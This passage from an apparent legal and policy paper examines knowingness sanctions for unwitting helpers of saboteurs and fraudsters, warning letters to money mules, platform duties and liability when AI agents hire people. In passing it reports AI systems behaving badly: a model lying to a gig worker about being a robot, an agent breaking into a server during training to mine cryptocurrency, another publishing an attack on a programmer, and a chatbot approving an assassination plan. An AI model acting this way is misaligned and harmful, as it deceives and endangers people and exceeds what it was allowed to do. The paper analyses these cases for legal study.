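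The rulers of Tlaxcala, a confederation surrounded by the Aztecs and their allies, could bargain for themselves. At first they fought Cortés. Fitch (2004), in *Cortes Meets Xicotencatl, Tlaxcala Chief*, reproduces Cortés's account of their surrender, in which the general Xicotencatl asks him to pardon their attacks because they had not "understood who we were". The wording may be Cortés's own, since he was writing to his king and had good reason to describe the Tlaxcalans as willing subjects. But the Tlaxcalans were hardly unwitting helpers. According to Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, their rulers were divided over whether to make peace, and they had seen that Spanish weapons could break up enemy formations, which would help against the Aztecs.

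In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, killing more than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans. Tlaxcala renewed the alliance but demanded more in return, including lordship over Huexotzinco, Cholula and Tepeyacac. The pay model would predict this, since helping Cortés now looked far more dangerous. Hassig sees the demands as a sign that Cortés's main supporter among the Tlaxcalan rulers had lost influence, and both explanations could be right. The Tlaxcalans also asked the Spanish crown for privileges in return for their help, and the Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes them reminding the crown of their services for centuries afterwards.

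Cortés needed Tlaxcala badly. Its people were cutting the timber for the thirteen ships he planned to use on the lake around the Aztec capital, and Tlaxcala later sent an army of a reported 60,000 men. Xicotencatl had opposed the alliance, but Cortés hanged him, supposedly for desertion, only after getting his ships and another strong local ally. Hassig doubts the desertion story and thinks Cortés was removing a political threat. If so, Xicotencatl was safe while Cortés needed Tlaxcala too much to risk offending it.

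The Tlaxcalans knew they were helping the Spaniards, but not what would come of it. Hassig argues that Mexico's Indigenous rulers treated the Spaniards as reinforcements in their existing wars and discovered too late that Cortés had other aims. A law that required knowledge of the hirer would have covered the Tlaxcalans, but one that required knowledge of his ultimate purpose might not have.

A modern recruit for a small job has far less to negotiate. When participants in RUSI's workshop contacted Russian recruiters undercover, the recruiters asked for a passport copy or basic personal details and then offered a list of tasks. A recruit can choose from such a list without knowing who wrote it.

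### When a knowledge requirement binds

A sanction that requires knowledge can seriously hinder a hirer if his plan needs at least one knowing helper who is hard to replace and within reach of the police. If the police can't reach her, d is close to zero, and so is the extra pay she asks for. If the plan can't work without her, her refusal stops it, no matter how many unwitting helpers are willing to do the rest.

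A hirer can depend on a service without depending on any particular person to provide it. Recruits paid in cryptocurrency usually have to turn it into cash, and RUSI considers the desks that do this the most vulnerable point in the payment chain. But Poland reportedly has more than 200 such desks, and one participant in RUSI's workshop knew of 15 operators on a single street in Toronto. The clerk also doesn't need to know what the customer did for the money. A threat to punish only clerks who knowingly help saboteurs will therefore rarely hinder the hirer.

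Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2004), in *Who's Who in Crime Networks. Wanted the Key Player*, looked for the person whose removal would reduce a group's crime the most. As Baccara and Bar-Isaac note, this approach takes the network as given. It is a good guide for police deciding whom to arrest today, but the arrest may not hinder a hirer for long if they can recruit a substitute next week.

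The sanction also can't cost the hirer more than his cheapest alternative to paying for the added risk. Suppose that a plan's success is worth $300,000 to him, and that the plan uses one knowing helper, who asks for an extra $80,000 because of the sanction. He could do without her by spending another $6,000, but the chance of success would fall from 60 to 50 per cent, an expected loss of $30,000. He will do without her, because that costs him $36,000 rather than $80,000. If Parliament doubles the penalty and she asks for an extra $160,000, he will still do without her, and the sanction will still cost him $36,000.

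### Whether the hirer can redesign the plan

A capable hirer may keep replacing knowing helpers with cheaper alternatives until no knowing helper is left to sanction. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) assume a similar response in *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks*, where terrorist networks adjust their structure to the legal limits on interrogation. Lawmakers should expect hirers to adjust to the mental element of an offence too, if it affects them enough.

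Russia turned to proxies after its officers were expelled, which is good evidence that it can adapt but weaker evidence about sanctions on collaborators. There is no sign that a stricter knowledge requirement contributed to the change.

The new arrangement still needs people who know what they are doing. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit Disposable Saboteurs in Europe* (2026), officials told the Financial Times that Russia had given the recruiting to former members of the Wagner Group who had previously signed up men in poor Russian regions to fight in Ukraine. That experience may be hard to replace. Schuurman's finding that officers work through handlers and intermediaries suggests that someone between the officer and the recruit often knows a good deal. But if such people can work from abroad, Russia can keep them and still escape most of the sanction.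 If AI agents recruited the helpers, as in one of Krook's scenarios, the plan might not need a human recruiter.

Some jobs have to be done on the spot by somebody who understands them. An engineer who copies classified drawings can see that they are classified, even if he is wrong about who wants them. Few people have his access, so the hirer can't easily replace him with somebody less frightened. A warehouse beside a public road lacks this protection because almost anyone can walk up to it. Knowledge-based sanctions should therefore protect secrets and guarded sites more than ordinary buildings. Hirers reuse even low-level agents often enough to suggest that a local helper who has proved reliable is worth keeping.

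The redesigned plan may also be worse, and the authorities can sometimes make it worse still. In one version of their 2006 model, Baccara and Bar-Isaac find that the police may do better by leaving one member unwatched and watching the rest equally. The organisation then gives that member everyone's secrets, but he does less for it because nobody has a hold over him. This works only if the organisation believes that the police will go on ignoring him, even though they have a strong reason to arrest him once he holds the secrets.

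How much a worse plan hinders the hirer depends on what he wants. RUSI's participants stressed that even failed sabotage can serve Russia's purposes, because it frightens people, occupies the police and reveals weaknesses in security. In the example of the $300,000 plan, switching to ignorant helpers reduced the chance of success, at an expected cost to the hirer of $30,000. If a failed attempt is nearly as useful to him as a successful one, most of that loss disappears, and the sanction costs him little more than the $6,000 he spent on doing without the knowing helper.

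## Warning helpers and giving duties to platforms

If a hirer can replace frightened helpers with ignorant ones, longer sentences won't do much to stop him. The authorities can hinder him in two other ways without punishing people for being fooled. They can tell helpers what they are part of, so that anyone who carries on does so knowingly, and they can put duties on gatekeepers such as banks and gig platforms.

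### Warning letters to money mules

Most of the experience with warning helpers comes from cases involving money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on for someone else. *Money Mules*, from the FBI's internet crime centre, IC3, sorts them into three classes. Unwitting mules believe they are helping an employer or a romantic partner, witting mules ignore warning signs or are wilfully blind to them, and complicit mules know they are part of a crime. Witting mules generally start out unwitting, so there is often a period when a clear warning might still change what they do.

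American agencies have sent warning letters in a series of campaigns. The Social Security Administration's inspector general reported over 500 letters in the 2019 round (SSA OIG, 2019). The US Department of Justice counted about 4,670 in 2021, and *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules* reports about 2,970 for 2024. Prosecutors charged a little over 20 people in the 2024 round, fewer than one for every hundred letters.

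According to the COPS Office, the part of the Justice Department that works with local police, investigators use the letters to tell the recipient that they believe she has been facilitating a fraud, explain briefly how it works, and warn her that continuing could have serious criminal or civil consequences. Agents often ask her to sign for the letter. If she continues, prosecutors can show that she had been warned.

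A warning letter changes nearly every term except the penalty in the earlier formula for the extra pay a helper asks. A woman who suspected nothing asked for nothing extra. Once she has read the letter, she is almost sure the job is criminal, and prosecutors might have a 95 per cent chance of proving that she knew. If her chance of being caught stays at 20 per cent and the penalty would still cost her $500,000, she should now want about $95,000 more. She should probably want more than that, because the police have her name and may be more likely to catch her.

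But the letter arrives after the mule has moved some money. That is acceptable with fraud, where a mule may make many transfers and the first does limited damage. A warning after the first task would not have helped the woman in Mykolaiv who put down a bag with a bomb in it.

### Whether people stop when warned

The COPS Office says the "vast majority" of recipients stop moving money for fraud schemes, but it gives no figures. Bethencourt (2019) reports the closest figure. James Barnacle, who ran the FBI's money laundering unit, told a conference that 15 per cent of the people his agents had interviewed were still working as mules. That would be about 45 of the roughly 300 people the agents had visited. Banks had flagged all of them repeatedly, and they had moved an average of $1.7 million each, so they may have been more committed than ordinary mules. The figure also leaves out anyone whose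 later activity the FBI did not notice.

Neither statement shows that the warnings made people stop, because many would have stopped anyway. Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues (2026), in *Lived experiences of money muling*, surveyed 99 British people who said they had acted as money mules. Their involvement typically lasted less than a month, and 36 per cent of the reported activities were one-offs. If an agency sends a letter six weeks later and counts the recipient's good behaviour as a success, it may be crediting the letter when the person had already stopped. The survey isn't representative, but the problem would arise with any sample in which short episodes are common.

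British police use similar "cease and desist" notices. Some law enforcement workers in that study praised them, but nobody has fully evaluated their use with mules. Insurance Times' *IFED sees success combating low level insurance fraud* reports that, according to the police unit for insurance fraud in London, only one of the 48 people who received notices in the first year had reoffended. This figure has the same weakness, since it is unclear how many of the 48 would have reoffended without a notice.

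The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) has a much larger sample, of 1,041 people whom police had referred to a programme that steers people away from hacking. By September 2025, 144 of them, or 13.8 per cent, had a proven offence of any kind, compared with a national benchmark of about 29 per cent. But the benchmark covers people who had been convicted or cautioned, and many of those referred had done much less. Six people, or 0.6 per cent, had a proven hacking offence. The agency compares this with a figure of 1.14 per cent for persistent hacking among teenagers, which is based on the teenagers' own reports. Most hacking never reaches a court, so proven offences would probably be rarer than self-reported hacking even if the programme did nothing. The agency says its analysis can't show cause and effect.

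The one study here with a matched comparison group is the least encouraging. *Bringing the Message Home* spent six months following 176 offenders who had received letters and 183 similar people who had not. Some recipients were slightly less likely to offend, while others offended sooner. The recipients weren't money mules, however, and reminding a burglar of something he already knows is different from telling a widower that his fiancée doesn't exist. That difference is the main argument for warning unwitting helpers, and it is a good one, but somebody should test it by sending letters to a random half of suspected mules a few weeks before the rest.

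Some people ignore the warnings. According to the US Department of Justice, a Californian woman signed for her warning letter in May 2019 and then received more than $1.8 million from fraud victims over the next two years. If that is true, the letter didn't stop her, but it would make it very hard for her to convince a jury that she didn't know about the fraud.

A recruiter can also counteract a warning. In the survey by Jeffreson and colleagues, 80 per cent of the activities began with a request from somebody the mule knew, online or in person. Some of the nine former mules they interviewed described recruiters who responded to doubts with reassurance and then with threats. One mule received a picture of her own passport and address from her recruiter. By then a mule may know what she is involved in but be too frightened to leave, which is why people in the study asked for anonymous helplines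 and other safe ways out.

### Warning people before anyone recruits them

A government that wants to reach helpers before their first job has to warn the whole public. In September 2025, Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA (2025), and three intelligence services launched a campaign called "Kein Wegwerf-Agent werden!" ("Don't become a disposable agent!"). It told social media users that recruits often don't know who is behind a job or what it is for, and that the work can lead to up to ten years in prison. Its stated aim was that people turn recruiters down and report them.

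Eight months later, members of parliament asked whether the campaign had worked. In *Einsatz und Gefährdungslage durch sogenannte Wegwerfagenten (Low Level Agenten)* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the government answered that it had attracted public attention and had therefore achieved its goal. Attracting attention is an easier goal than the original one. The government gave no public figures for refusals or reports. It gave parliament its assessment of the problem that recruits often don't know whom they work for only in a restricted answer.

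In its reply, the government conceded that a user can't tell at first glance that an account belongs to a foreign service. The task is a better clue, since an average user may be able to guess from the kind of job that an intelligence service is involved. A warning can therefore focus on tasks, which works even when the recruiter lies about who he is.

Ukraine's security service runs a Telegram chatbot, usually translated as "Burn the FSB-man", through which people can report attempts to recruit them. It had received 5,000 reports by April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025), and more than 18,000 by February 2026, according to LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026). That is an increase of roughly 1,300 a month. Many people recognised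 an approach and were willing to report it, although one recruiter may account for many reports, and a rise could mean more recruiting as well as more vigilance.

Olena Semykina, an adviser to the head of the service, told LB.ua that informing children doesn't work because they don't watch the news. Officers instead visited schools and handed out their phone numbers. A few days after one visit in Ternopil region, a student whom somebody had tried to recruit went to a police officer, and her report led to the handler. Officers also warned the children that they wouldn't earn 200 hryvnias but could be killed or maimed, as the boys in Ivano-Frankivsk were. A teenager who doesn't believe he will go to prison may still believe this warning. Jeffreson and colleagues were similarly told that campaigns about mules should talk about losing a bank account or a mortgage, because criminality feels abstract.

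Russian recruiters have adapted to the warnings. In 2025 they began telephoning elderly Ukrainians and claiming to be from the Ukrainian security service. One military pensioner was so convinced that when officers arrested him, he couldn't believe he hadn't been working for his own country. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU warns* (2026) reports dozens of such attempts in 2026, some with forged summonses. Another of its notices warns of fake copies of the chatbot. A campaign that teaches people to trust the security service can also help anyone who impersonates it. The service now tells people that it never sets them "tasks" or sends official documents through messaging apps, a rule they can apply without knowing who is calling.

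Warning people against a type of task makes them turn down honest work when most such tasks are honest. Ukrainians are supposed to report a stranger who offers money to photograph a building. Suppose that one such offer in a hundred in Ukraine is hostile. A single warning sign, as strong as the one assumed earlier, would raise the chance to about one in three, so refusing makes sense. At the much lower peacetime odds used earlier, the same sign raised the chance to only one in 2,000. A German who followed the Ukrainian advice literally would have to give up most photography errands.

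Public lists of hostile organisations, such as Britain's designated bodies, give another kind of notice. A bank can check every customer against the list overnight, but a courier who has met only a cutout doesn't know whose name to check. For a British helper who knows his client's name but missed the announcement, the list works as a legal presumption of notice, which lawmakers shouldn't confuse with actual notice.

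### Making AI agents identify themselves

When software hires people, the law can require that they be told they are dealing with software. Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act puts this duty on providers, the firms or people who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the interaction at the latest. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes an exception where this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million, or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover if that is more.

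The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed other parts of the Act, but Reed Smith (2026), another law firm, confirms that it did not postpone this duty. Accounts of Article 50 also mention 2 December 2026, which is the deadline for older systems to start marking the content they generate.

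The European Commission (2026) mentions AI agents alongside chatbots in its announcement of the guidelines. It is less clear whether the duty covers an agent that posts a job on a gig platform. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists four conditions, one of which is that the system and the person must communicate directly. A listing that sits on a website until somebody reads it looks more like an advertisement than a conversation. Once the worker applies and the agent answers his questions, the communication is direct and the duty should apply. On that reading, a worker could choose a job, travel to it and do it without being owed an explanation, as long as the agent never had to write to him.

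The marketplace isn't the provider of its clients' agents either, so Article 50(1) probably wouldn't have stopped RentAHuman from labelling every automated listing "human" by default. People seem to have posted about two-thirds of the listings there in February, so a provider would have a poor argument if it claimed that an AI is obviously the one hiring on such a site.

American states have narrower rules. California's bot law, passed in 2018, prohibits using a bot to deceive a Californian about its artificial identity in order to bring about a sale of goods or services. Gig workers sell services, so the law may protect them, but only if the person using the bot intended to mislead. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction generally has to disclose it if the customer clearly asks. The TaskRabbit worker clearly asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot, but he probably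 wouldn't count as a consumer because he was selling his labour.

Under these laws, a worker would learn only that he is dealing with an agent, not who is behind it or what the job is for. A Slovenian fine won't deter a hostile state that tells its agent to pose as a human, and the state can even benefit when others obey the law. Suppose that 500 of every 1,000 job offers come from agents, and that the law gets 490 of those labelled. Of the 510 offers without a label, only 10 come from agents, so a worker who sees no label should put the chance that he is dealing with software at 1 in 51 instead of 1 in 2. If the hostile agents are among those 10, the law has given him more reason to trust them.

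A disclosure rule still has some value against liars. If the main providers build their models to disclose that they are AI, a hirer who wants to hide this has to bypass that safeguard or use a cruder model. A proven lie is also good evidence for the worker, because it shows that he asked.

### When to make somebody else responsible

The law professor Reinier Kraakman set out the standard test for putting a duty on a third party in *Gatekeepers* (1986). He thought such liability made sense when four conditions held:

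1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers themselves can't deter it.
2. Private incentives don't already lead the gatekeeper to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives they have.
4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

The first condition clearly holds when the hirer is a handler in Moscow. The second depends on who is harmed. In June 2026, technology companies voluntarily disrupted millions of accounts that criminal groups in Southeast Asia were using to defraud Americans, according to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026). The victims were often the companies' own users, which gave the companies some reason to act without a legal duty. A gig platform has less reason to worry about a job photographing a building, because it earns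 its fee and any harm falls on the people who work there.

A legislature can create the missing incentive without requiring proof of what anybody knew. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, and the bank that received the money pays half of the refund. Banks therefore have a financial reason to find money mules among their customers, even if nobody could prove that they should have suspected them.

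Kraakman's third condition is the hardest to satisfy. RUSI used Lloyds Bank data to trace money leaving known mules' accounts, and found that a disproportionate share went to digital banks and other newer payment firms. Those firms' customers may move money more often, but the pattern would also fit criminals looking for the least demanding gatekeeper. If so, a duty that applied only to large, established firms would drive criminals to the small ones faster.

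The fourth condition depends mainly on how much of the job the gatekeeper sees. The invented photography market has three warning signs and 100 hostile jobs in ten million. A platform that reviewed every job showing at least two signs would review about 3,030 jobs, 50 of them hostile. At £5 a review, that is roughly £300 for each hostile job reviewed, far less than the cost of making every worker check every client.

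If the hirer divides each job among several platforms, none of them sees more than one sign. A platform that reviews every job with a particular sign would then check about 100,000 jobs, of which 50 are hostile, at a cost of £10,000 per hostile job. Like the helpers, it probably wouldn't recognise the hostile jobs even then, because its reviewer has only one sign to go on.

### What banks can see, and what they can't say

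Banks have partly solved this by reporting to an authority that can combine what they send. In most countries they must identify their customers, watch for unusual payments and report their suspicions. The FBI relied on such reports in its search for money mules. It found 6,000 suspects in three months of reports that used the words "money mule", then kept only those whom at least five institutions had flagged. Each bank saw only part of what a person was doing. Gig platforms have no comparable authority to report to, and lawmakers who want to address divided jobs would need to create one.

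The same system makes it harder to warn the helper. American banks may not tell a customer that they have filed a report about him, and British law makes it an offence to tip him off if that could harm an investigation. The reason for these rules is obvious when the customer is a criminal, but when he has been duped, the only institution that has noticed a problem often can't explain it to him, and he may go on believing his employer.

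Jeffreson and colleagues describe a woman whose bank closed her account after a single transaction and gave no reason. She had to ask for her credit file, where she found the phrase "misuse of facilities", which she didn't understand. Others found that fraud markers made it harder to get jobs and housing. Banks are supposed to be stopping the money, but to the mule their actions can look much like a punishment imposed without a court asking what she knew.

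Bank staff in the study noticed that unwitting mules usually answered questions and sent screenshots of their conversations with the recruiter, while customers the bank presumed guilty went silent or kept changing their story. This is a sensible reason to ask customers questions before closing their accounts. Their responses aren't proof, because a frightened dupe may also go silent, and the bank may have presumed some customers guilty partly because they were silent.

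### The North Korean remote workers

North Korea sends thousands of technology workers to earn money abroad, and many take remote jobs with Western companies under false or stolen identities. They need people in the right country to receive the employers' laptops and keep them switched on, so that the workers appear to be there. The American cases against these laptop hosts show how prosecutors have distinguished helpers from victims.

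Christina Chapman, of Arizona, kept laptops at her home for workers who got jobs at 309 American companies. The scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Prosecutors had a message in which she told her contacts that she could go to federal prison for falsifying documents, which would have made it hard for her to claim she thought this was ordinary office work.

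In November 2025 three men, Audricus Phagnasay, Jason Salazar and Alexander Travis, pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud. They had lent their identities to workers they knew were abroad and hosted the laptops. Travis, who was in the US Army at the time, received at least $51,000. The other two received less than $5,000 each.

All four admitted fraud offences, and Chapman also admitted identity theft and money laundering. These charges depend on a lie to an employer, so prosecutors had to show that the hosts knew about the lie, but not that they knew the worker was North Korean. A host who knows nothing about the hirer can still be guilty, much as the Leyton arsonists were guilty of arson. The charge would not fit a host who believed he was looking after computers for an honest firm with staff in another state.

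The Justice Department treated the employers as victims, along with the people whose names the workers had used. But the employers were also in a position to screen the workers, and they had paid wages to a country under sanctions. The Treasury can impose civil penalties for that without proving fault, as it did in the false eyelashes case. Treating companies as victims makes it easier for them to come forward when they discover they have hired a North Korean worker, and the information is probably worth more than the fine. But it also gives them less reason to check carefully before hiring. A compromise would be to keep the penalty but waive it for companies that made reasonable checks and reported promptly.

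Each of the 309 companies knew of its own employee and the address where his laptop was, but even a careful employer could not see the dozens of other laptops in Chapman's house. A courier company that delivered many of the laptops might have noticed more, but it handles parcels for thousands of home businesses and has no reason to know which ones are suspicious.

### How much a platform has to know

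In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether large platforms are liable to the victims of people who use them. An Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that lets victims recover damages from anyone who aids and abets an act of terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The relatives said the companies had known for years that Islamic State was using their services to recruit and raise money, that their algorithms had recommended its posts, and that the companies had done too little to remove those posts.

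The justices ruled unanimously for the companies. They held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and that courts must weigh knowledge and the amount of help together. The companies had treated Islamic State like any of their billion other users, and nothing connected their services to this particular attack. General knowledge that some users are terrorists was not enough, the Court reasoned, because otherwise a phone company could be liable for every crime people arranged by telephone.

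The opinion used an older case, *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), as its guide. Linda Hamilton lived with Bernard Welch, a burglar who killed a doctor during a break-in. She had never been near the scene, but she typed his letters, kept his accounts and handled payments for the stolen goods. She said she hadn't known where the goods came from. Each piece of paperwork was innocent enough by itself, but she had seen nearly all of it. An appeals court held her liable for the death because she had done this work for five years while he went out at night and came back with stolen silver.

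Under *Taamneh*, a gig platform that merely knows some clients have harmful aims is closer to Twitter than to Hamilton. It could lose that protection if it gave a suspicious client special help, and the justices left room for unusual cases, such as a seller of dangerous goods. But the ordinary American law of aiding and abetting won't make platforms look for hostile jobs. If anything, it gives them a small reason not to, because a platform that investigates a client gains the specific knowledge that might make it liable. A legislature that wants platforms to look has to require it, and should protect those that look in good faith and miss something.

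The European Union's Digital Services Act doesn't allow member states to impose a general duty to monitor users, but a sufficiently precise complaint about a particular item counts as giving the platform actual knowledge of it. Such a complaint works like a warning letter to the platform. It is effective when a careful reader could see that a listing is illegal. But an advertisement for someone to photograph a warehouse appears lawful, so a complaint about it usually wouldn't oblige the platform to act.

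### Tracing an agent to a person

Researchers have proposed giving AI agents identifiers, so that a platform could recognise an agent and find whoever was responsible for it. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an identifier to an agent's actions, possibly with information about the system and the people behind it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, describes how this might work with existing login technology. The agent would carry credentials showing which person had authorised it and what it was allowed to do.

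A gig platform could then refuse listings from agents without such credentials. The worker wouldn't have to judge the client or even learn its name. The police could trace a listing to a person, so the cutout would no longer hide them. Credentials are more useful than an "AI" label because they identify somebody to hold responsible.

A weakness of registering agents is that people rent out their identities. In February, clients on RentAHuman were offering about $13 for opening an account. A hirer could presumably pay someone a similar amount to register an agent, and the police would trace the identifier to another unwitting helper. The North Korean workers used Travis's name and 68 stolen ones to get past checks designed for the same purpose. An agent can also operate a website through a browser and pass for a person, so a platform would have to verify its human clients too if it wanted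 to keep out unidentified agents.

### False alarms and honest workers

A system that checks everybody will mostly inconvenience honest people. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because an alert on his credit report showed that his name matched one on the Treasury's list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The credit agency, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued TransUnion, and when the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court ten years later, it covered a class of 8,185 people with such alerts on their files. A dealer who ignored an alert risked a penalty, while this dealer still made the sale after refusing Ramirez, because Ramirez's wife bought the car.

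Gig platforms would face the same choice with smaller sums at stake. If a platform earns £2 from an errand and risks a £10,000 fine for a hostile one, it does better to reject any job with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of being hostile. In the photography market, that means rejecting every job with even one warning sign. Fining platforms for failing to run a reasonable screening system would avoid this, because they wouldn't pay for each hostile job they missed. The system could perhaps use simple rules like those tested on RentAHuman's listings.

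Platforms may also collect data on the worker when they need it on the client. Workers are easier to check because they want to be paid and will hand over a passport, while clients can take their business elsewhere. But a worker's passport doesn't identify who is hiring him, and a hostile service would like to have a log of everywhere he has been. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that greater visibility into agents could threaten privacy and concentrate power in whoever holds the records. A drafter can limit these risks by requiring platforms to verify the client, keep the record for a fixed period and release it only under a court order.

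Requiring platforms to keep a verified client name for each task would sometimes protect the worker. If Premise had been required to do this, an investigator could have checked the accusations against its contributors in Ukraine the same day.

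## Applying the sanction when an AI agent does the hiring

When somebody tricks an innocent person into carrying out a crime, English law treats the trickster as the offender. That rule may not apply to anyone when an AI agent does the hiring, because the person who started the agent may have asked for something legal. The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) points out that an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. If no person or company is liable for what the system did, lawyers call the result a liability gap.

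### Krook's twenty outcomes

In March 2026 Krook examined this gap in criminal law by imagining five situations in which an AI agent organises a crime and hires people online to do the physical work. For each, he considered whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker would be liable.

In one situation, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and discovers weeks later that it has set up a pyramid scheme, using workers from the freelancing site Fiverr. In another, the user wants to rob a bank and gets an agent to organise the help. The other three involve a user whom nobody can identify, a group of users with nobody in charge, and a chain of agents that hire other agents. This is how he assessed the humans:

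| Situation | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond a lawful request | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| The user wants a crime | Liable | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users give instructions | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
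| Agents hire other agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

The agent itself is never liable, which brings the number of outcomes to twenty. Krook counts one in which the party is clearly liable, ten that depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. He doesn't show how he got these totals, but they add up if he counted the two "unlikely" developers among the ten and the "very unlikely" one among the nine.

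The count of nine makes the gap look larger than it is. Five are software, which nobody expected to see prosecuted. Another is the user whom nobody can identify, but being unidentified doesn't make that user innocent. The other three are the user and the developer of the agent that exceeded its orders, and the developer whose agents hired other agents.

Counting parties also doesn't show how many crimes would go unpunished, since one guilty person per crime is often enough for a conviction. In all five situations, the worker could be that person if he knew what he was doing. The most worrying case is the pyramid scheme run by workers who suspected nothing, because everyone involved may be innocent.

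A court can sometimes sentence a person who was encouraged by a chatbot without deciding whether anyone is responsible for the chatbot. The John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI* recounts how Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 after discussing his plans with a chatbot. When he said he intended to assassinate the Queen, the chatbot replied "That's very wise", according to Krook, who thinks a human friend who said the same would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge could sentence Chail without settling who was responsible for the chatbot because the crossbow and the plan were his.

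### Whether existing law already covers most of this

One objection to Krook is that none of this is very new. People have always been able to hire someone to make money without asking how, and the law has rules about what they are responsible for. The victims of the pyramid scheme could sue the user for damages. Some crimes require only recklessness or serious negligence. A worker who deliberately ignores obvious signs is wilfully blind whether his client is a person or a program. Many serious crimes also need at least one helper who understands what is going on.

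Much of this is right, but an AI agent isn't quite like an employee. When an employee cheats a customer at work, the customer can often make the employer pay, because the employer is liable for the employee's legal wrong. Software can't commit a legal wrong, so the victim has to show that the user or developer was at fault. The Law Commission gives the example of a cleaning robot that injures a baby for reasons nobody can discover. Some injury of this kind was foreseeable, since the robot and the baby were in the same house. But if the makers took every reasonable precaution, a negligence claim against them would fail.

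The Law Commission's criminal example is a company that lets an AI system write to investors without anybody checking the letters. The system learns that false statements bring in more money. To convict the company, prosecutors would have to prove that it knew a statement was false or that it knowingly took an unreasonable risk. Knowledge would be hard to prove because nobody at the company read the letters, and recklessness might be too if the company had tested the system carefully. This leaves a gap in liability, although the Law Commission adds that the gap isn't necessarily a defect. People already suffer harm for which nobody is liable, and lawmakers may decide to treat some harm from AI the same way.

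The gap should also shrink as incidents accumulate, because each one makes the next easier to foresee. Krook cites an Alibaba agent that broke into a server during training to mine cryptocurrency, without being asked. Another agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. Someone who knows about such cases and still gives an agent a payment card and a vague instruction will find it harder to claim surprise.

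Some users may be vague on purpose. A man who wants the proceeds of a crime without the blame has a good reason to type "make me lots of money" and leave the method to the software. Prosecutors could argue that he was wilfully blind, but they would have to prove that he strongly suspected what the agent would do. His chat logs might help them prove this if he had asked the agent about risky methods before making the vague request.

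Krook also overstates liability under existing law in one place and understates it in another. He writes that a user who wanted one crime can be liable for a worse one of the same kind if he foresaw that it might happen. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that test in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of what the defendant intended. He also writes that helpers are immune if the user gives up the plan, unless they encouraged him. But since the Serious Crime Act 2007, people in England can be guilty of assisting a crime that never happens.

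### Strict liability for risks that everyone knows

Krook proposes making users and workers strictly liable for "common knowledge risks" and creating offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI model's safeguards. He also thinks courts may come to expect workers hired by an AI agent to take reasonable care, for example by asking questions before accepting a huge transfer of money.

The proposal depends heavily on what counts as common knowledge. It may soon be common knowledge that AI agents sometimes hire people for frauds. But that risk would apply to every job an agent offers, so knowing about it wouldn't help a worker decide which ones to refuse. The rule would be fairer if it required common knowledge of a more specific risk, such as that of receiving money and passing it on at an agent's request. It would then also be close to the existing "should have known" offences, except that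 a worker who had never heard of the risk would have no defence.

Under the Animals Act 1971, one of Krook's models, the keeper of a dangerous animal must pay for the damage it does, even if he was careful. This is a civil rule, so he pays compensation and doesn't go to prison. He has also chosen to keep the animal and can buy insurance. The same is true of someone who lets an AI agent act on its own with a payment card, so there is a good case for making users pay for the damage their agents do. The worker is more like a passer-by who agrees to hold the animal's lead briefly. If he suspects nothing, convicting him would be as pointless and unjust as it is when the hirer is human.

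The offence of bypassing safeguards is easier to defend because it requires intent. Krook admits it could burden people who test safeguards for research, but a legislature could exempt them.

### A hirer the statutes don't mention

So far the helper has been ignorant or careless, but he could also know everything. An AI agent might tell him that it plans to put a supermarket chain's main warehouse out of action and that no government or person is behind it. If he photographs the building for it anyway, it is hard to find a British law against collaborators that he has broken.

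Many of the offences in the *National Security Act 2023* require a link to a foreign power. The Act defines a foreign power by a closed list: a foreign head of state in their public capacity, a foreign government and its agencies, an authority that runs a foreign territory, and a governing political party. An AI system that acts for none of these doesn't count as a foreign power.

Section 3 of the *National Security Act 2023*, on assisting a foreign intelligence service, would cover someone hired by an AI agent only if the agent was doing intelligence work for a foreign power. A court would also have to accept that a program could be a "person" doing such work, which seems unlikely.

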